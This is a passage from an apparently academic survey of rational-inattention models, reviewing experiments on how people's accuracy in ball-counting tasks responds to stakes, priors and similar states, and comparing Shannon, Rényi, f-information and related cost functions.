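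Subjects moved in the same direction. In state 2 they took the mild bet 28% of the time without the gamble and 56% with it, while in state 1 the share barely changed (5% and 7%). The effect was individually significant for 39% of the 28 subjects. The increase in state 2 rules out models with fixed information, such as the signal detection theory that psychologists use, but is compatible with every cost function discussed so far.

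### Higher stakes

In the second experiment, subjects named the majority colour for 5, 40, 70 or 95 points towards a $40 prize. Their average accuracy rose from 67% at the lowest stake to 75% at the highest, as the attention-cycles condition requires, and 81% of subjects showed no significant violation of either Caplin–Dean condition. These conditions are easy to satisfy with two actions and two states. However, Caplin and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on capacity, reject a fixed capacity using these data and other experiments on counting balls and recognising shapes. They do not reject it for judging angles, where effort may not help much.

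Accuracy rises far less than the Shannon cost predicts. A Shannon agent who is right 67% of the time for a reward of 5 points should be wrong only about once in 700,000 tries for 95 points. The accuracy of the KL and Rényi agents from the last section rises more slowly with the reward, but should still reach 98% and 97%.

Pooling exaggerates the gap because subjects differ widely. Some were nearly always right even for 5 points and others guessed almost at random even for 95, so neither group's accuracy changed much with the stakes. Dean and Neligh therefore also compared each subject's accuracy at pairs of stakes. Of 221 comparisons, 66 showed a significantly smaller improvement than the Shannon cost implies and 8 a significantly larger one. So the failure is not only an artefact of averaging, although 21 of the 48 subjects in this comparison showed no violation in either direction.

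### Different priors

The third experiment kept the prize at $10 and raised the prior probability of state 1 from 0.5 to 0.6, 0.75 and 0.85. Subjects mostly used their information well. Few violated the action-switches condition, so there was little sign of base-rate neglect, the tendency to ignore prior odds.

Under locally invariant posteriors, a subject whose belief in state 1 reached only 0.7 at even odds should stop learning and always name state 1 once the prior on state 1 exceeds 0.7. About 30% of the subjects who should have stopped did so, a higher share than among those who should have kept learning. The subjects who should have kept learning should also have had the same posteriors as at even odds. They did at a prior of 0.6, but at 0.75 and 0.85 their posterior belief in state 2 when they named it was significantly lower. In the pooled data, subjects who named state 2 were right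 76% of the time at even odds, 67% at a prior of 0.75 and 49% at 0.85.

The observed drop counts against uniformly posterior-separable costs, but not against posterior separability in general, which allows $G$ to change with the prior. A cost that depends only on the experiment also predicts a drop. For example, suppose a KL agent with equal coefficients is 90% sure of whichever state she names when the prior is even. When the prior on state 1 is 0.75, she is only 85% sure when she names state 2. The observed drop is larger, and some of it may come from subjects who did not fully take in the new prior.

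### States that look alike

The fourth experiment used between 8 and 20 equally likely states, centred on 50 red balls, and paid $10 for naming the majority colour. Invariance under compression implies that accuracy should be the same at 51 red balls as at 60. Instead, the chance of a correct answer rose by about 3 percentage points with each extra ball away from an even split.

Dean and Neligh repeated the experiment with a grid of letters in which one letter appeared more often than the others. Subjects had to say whether that letter came before or after N in the alphabet. M looks no more like O than A does, so the letter's distance from N should not affect how hard it is to find. The estimated effect of distance was 0.1 percentage points per letter, which is indistinguishable from zero. The axiom therefore seems a reasonable approximation when the way payoffs divide the states is unrelated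 to how the states look.

The result with balls is well established, and it agrees with the S-shaped response curves found in other perception experiments. But it does not identify which similarity-based cost is right, since several of them can produce such curves. Zhang notes that models in which the subject receives a noisy internal signal she cannot control can produce them too. Varying the stakes is more informative than looking at the shape of the curve, because a higher prize makes the curve steeper under the Fisher information cost, while a fixed signal leaves the subject's information unchanged.

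The 2018 version of Dean and Neligh fits several costs to all of these results. The best ones combine neighbourhoods with either a generalised entropy or a nonlinear function of mutual information.

### Three actions for two states

Denti asked whether any posterior-separable cost could explain the same data, and found some choices that none could explain. The average choices in the stakes experiment do satisfy Denti's condition, which for guesses at even odds requires only that the revealed beliefs move further apart as the stakes rise. The revealed beliefs that the state is 1 are 0.65 and 0.30 for 5 points, and they move further apart with each increase in the stakes, reaching 0.74 and 0.23 for 95 points.

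Choices from menus with more actions than states are harder to reconcile with posterior-separable costs, because an agent with such a cost needs no more than two actions when there are two states. Bordoli and Iijima found that 64% of subjects used all three actions in one of the two experiments that added a gamble (1.1 and 2.1 in the published paper), and 69% did in the other.

Ties cannot plausibly explain this. With a mild bet of 40 and 55 points, a Shannon agent combines the gamble with the safe action if her multiplier is above 83 points, and with the mild bet if it is below 83. She uses all three actions only if it is exactly 83.

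Random error can explain it much more easily. The count includes anyone who took each action at least once, and each subject faces the menu 75 times. If she uses only two actions on purpose but presses the button for the third by mistake in 1.4% of trials, she has about a 65% chance of taking it at least once. Stray choices do occur. In the experiment on priors, 35% of the subjects who should have stopped learning at a prior of 0.6 never named the less likely state, and another 15% named it only once or twice in 50 trials.

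Drifting attention has the same effect. Subjects in the stakes experiment were more accurate in their first block of trials than later, so their costs seem to change during a session. A Shannon agent whose multiplier drifts from 70 to 100 switches from the mild bet to the safe action halfway through, and her pooled choices include all three actions.

The counts are therefore weak evidence on their own. How often and when each subject takes her least-used action would be more informative. Slips should be rare and unrelated to the state, and drift should produce long runs of one action followed by long runs of another. A subject who prefers to combine three actions would take each regularly throughout the session.

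### Bending a posterior-separable cost

One response, proposed by Denti, is to make the cost a convex, increasing function of a posterior-separable cost. The marginal cost of learning then rises with the amount learned, so accuracy responds less to incentives. For example, if the cost is proportional to mutual information raised to the power 4.1, an agent who is right 67% of the time when the reward is 5 points would be right 72% of the time for 40 points and 75% for 95. These figures are close to the pooled averages of 67%, 71% and 75%.

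Convexity also makes a third, safe action worthwhile. If the agent takes it some of the time, she learns less overall, which lowers the marginal cost of learning in the remaining trials. She mixes the two patterns in proportions that leave her indifferent between them, and a small change in payoffs only shifts those proportions.

Bordoli and Iijima's Rényi cost is an example. The order-½ agent of the last section is right 80% of the time for a prize of 1. At that prize, it is worth combining a safe alternative with both guesses if the alternative pays between 0.667 and 0.698. At a prize of 10, the range is 8.6 to 9.5. Bordoli and Iijima interpret the three-action counts as agreeing with this prediction.

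The agreement is loose. Dean and Neligh used four versions of the mild bet, and the order-½ agent combines all three actions only when her cost multiplier falls within a certain band. The top of the band is 1% above the bottom for the bet that pays 40 and 55, and 4%, 6% and 11% above it for the other three. Subjects' costs differ so much that it is hard to believe two-thirds of the subjects fell into bands this narrow. If subjects chose the third action deliberately, the cost must be more strongly curved than the Rényi cost of order ½.

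### f-information

The f-information of Bloedel and colleagues starts from a reference distribution $\nu$ over signals. An experiment is expensive if its signal distributions lie far from $\nu$, and the agent may use whichever $\nu$ makes the total smallest:

$$I_f(\mu)=\min_\nu\ \sum_s \nu(s)\,f\!\left(\frac{\mu_1(s)}{\nu(s)},\dots,\frac{\mu_n(s)}{\nu(s)}\right).$$

Here $f$ is a nonnegative convex function that equals zero when all its arguments are 1. An uninformative experiment has zero cost because its signal distribution is the same in every state, and $\nu$ can equal that distribution. If $f$ is $\sum_i q_i(x_i\ln x_i-x_i+1)$, the minimizing $\nu$ is the average signal distribution and the cost is mutual information.

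To see why every posterior-separable cost belongs to this class, normalise $G$ so that it is zero at the prior and nowhere negative, and let

$$f(x)=m\,G\!\left(\frac{q_1x_1}{m},\dots,\frac{q_nx_n}{m}\right),\qquad m=\sum_i q_ix_i .$$

When $x_i=\mu_i(s)/\nu(s)$, the arguments of $G$ are the posterior after signal $s$, and $m$ is the overall probability of $s$ divided by $\nu(s)$. Multiplying by $\nu(s)$ cancels the reference distribution and leaves the overall probability of $s$ times $G$ at the posterior. Summing over signals gives the expected value of $G$.

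For other functions $f$ the choice of $\nu$ matters, and this makes the cost convex. If a coin flip determines which of two experiments is run, the agent can always mix their reference distributions in the same proportions. This gives exactly the average cost, and sometimes another $\nu$ gives a lower one.

The choice rule follows from a first-order condition. Let each signal recommend an action, and fix $\nu$. Raising the probability of action $a$ in state $i$ gains $q_iu(a,i)$ and costs the slope of $f$ in its $i$-th argument. At an interior optimum, the difference between the two must be the same number $\lambda_i$ for every action that the agent uses, since her probabilities in state $i$ add up to 1. Solving this condition for the probabilities means inverting the slopes of $f$. The slopes of its convex conjugate, $f^*(y)=\max_x\,[\sum_i x_iy_i-f(x)]$, do exactly that, so

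$$P(a\mid i)=\nu(a)\,\frac{\partial f^*}{\partial y_i}\quad\text{at}\quad y_j=q_ju(a,j)-\lambda_j\ \text{ for every state } j.$$

Under the Shannon cost, the slope is an exponential function of the payoff and $\nu(a)$ is the overall frequency of the action, which gives the Matějka–McKay formula. In general, the numbers $\lambda_i$ and the weights $\nu(a)$ solve a smaller problem, as the action frequencies did before. An economist can thus choose $f^*$ according to how strongly choices should respond to payoffs.

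### Estimating the curvature

The costs with parameter $\alpha$ that Ui studies belong to this class, and their best reference distribution has an explicit formula. Except for the Shannon cost, each is a convex, increasing function of a posterior-separable cost, so it also has the form Denti recommended.

The case $\alpha=3$ has a simple interpretation when there are two equally likely states. Let $V$ be the share of the agent's initial variance that she expects to remain after learning. The cost is then

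$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\Big(\frac1V-1\Big).$$

The 80% test leaves 64% of the variance, so it costs $0.28\kappa$. A 90% test leaves 36% and costs $0.89\kappa$.

Ui estimates $\alpha$ from Dean and Neligh's stakes experiment in two ways. If all subjects share one cost function, the estimate is about 24, which implies that accuracy barely responds to the stakes. If each subject has her own multiplier $\kappa$ and only $\alpha$ is common, the estimate falls to 3.18. The difference comes from the subjects who are accurate at every stake and those who guess at every stake, because a shared cost function can match both groups only by making everyone unresponsive to the stakes.

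At 3.18, an agent who is right 67% of the time for 5 points would be right 91% of the time for 95 points. If a subject's multiplier drifts during the session, pooling her choices also makes her response look flatter than it is at any one moment, so even 3.18 may be too high.

This value of $\alpha$ also makes the three-action counts easier to believe. For the four versions of the mild bet, an agent with $\alpha=3$ uses all three actions if her multiplier lies in a band whose top is 6%, 33%, 38% or 144% above its bottom. These bands are much wider than the Rényi agent's. The curvature that Ui estimated from the stakes experiment therefore partly explains this separate anomaly.

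### When someone else's answer is available

Dasaratha and He (2026), in *Attention and Social Learning*, test posterior separability in a different way. Their 993 online subjects looked at a grid of 225 balls, 115 of one colour and 110 of another. In the first phase, 600 subjects named the majority colour and were right 63% of the time for a prize of $0.05 and 69% for $1.25. Accuracy hardly changed when the prize was 25 times as large, which repeats Dean and Neligh's result.

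In the second phase, a subject studied the grid, made a first guess, saw how an earlier participant had answered about the same coin toss, and then made a final guess that earned $0.50 if it was right. She knew all this in advance. Following a peer who is right 63% of the time gives her a 63% chance of the bonus in either state, so the peer's answer works like a safe action. With even odds and a posterior-separable cost, she should either follow the peer without looking at the grid or study the grid and ignore the peer. Yet among subjects who spent at least ten seconds on the grid, 20% changed their guess when the peer contradicted it.

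Random slips are a less convincing explanation here than in the three-action counts, because one change in five is not rare. The subjects behave like someone who has learned a little and still takes the safe action, which a convex cost allows. They may also have been unable to control what they learned. Someone who has counted half of the grid has some evidence, whether or not she would have chosen to stop there. Dasaratha and He therefore conclude that if the subjects are rational, either posterior separability or the assumption that people can choose any experiment must be abandoned.

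Their other finding is less informative about the cost. Posterior-separable costs imply that subjects should study the grid at least as carefully when their peer had weaker incentives, but subjects paired with such peers spent significantly less time on it. However, second-phase subjects estimated average accuracy at 57% for low-paid peers and 60% for high-paid peers, so they had little reason to treat the two groups differently. They had also just completed two practice rounds at the same pay as their peers, and may have carried over their level of effort.

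### Additivity

None of these experiments tests additivity directly, because none compares the cost of two independent pieces of evidence with the cost of each. The stakes experiment bears on it indirectly, through the theorem of Mu and colleagues that every additive, Blackwell-monotone cost for two states is a weighted sum of Rényi divergences. Raising accuracy from 67% to 75% multiplies the marginal cost of accuracy by 1.73 for the divergence of order ½, by 1.65 for the KL divergence and by less for higher orders. Under any additive cost that treats the two states alike, a subject who is right 67% of the time for 5 points should therefore be right 75% of the time for less than 9 points, but the average subject needed 95.

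Differences between subjects account for part of this gap, as they do for the Shannon cost. But Ui's estimate allows for these differences and still suggests that marginal cost rises faster than additivity permits. With $\alpha=3$ and even odds, two independent runs of the 80% test cost exactly twice as much as one, but three runs cost 3.5 times as much. So the evidence suggests that looking harder at one screen has increasing marginal costs.

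That conclusion concerns mental effort. The prices a laboratory charges for tests can be additive even if the effort of reading the results is not. To test the axiom for attention, an experimenter would have to measure what subjects are willing to give up for the equivalent of two independent tests. Two runs of the 80% test lead to three different beliefs, and subjects with a posterior-separable cost would choose these only if they were indifferent between them and an alternative. The experimenter would therefore have to adjust each subject's payoffs until the subject is indifferent. This takes many trials, and the subject's attention may drift more as the session gets longer.
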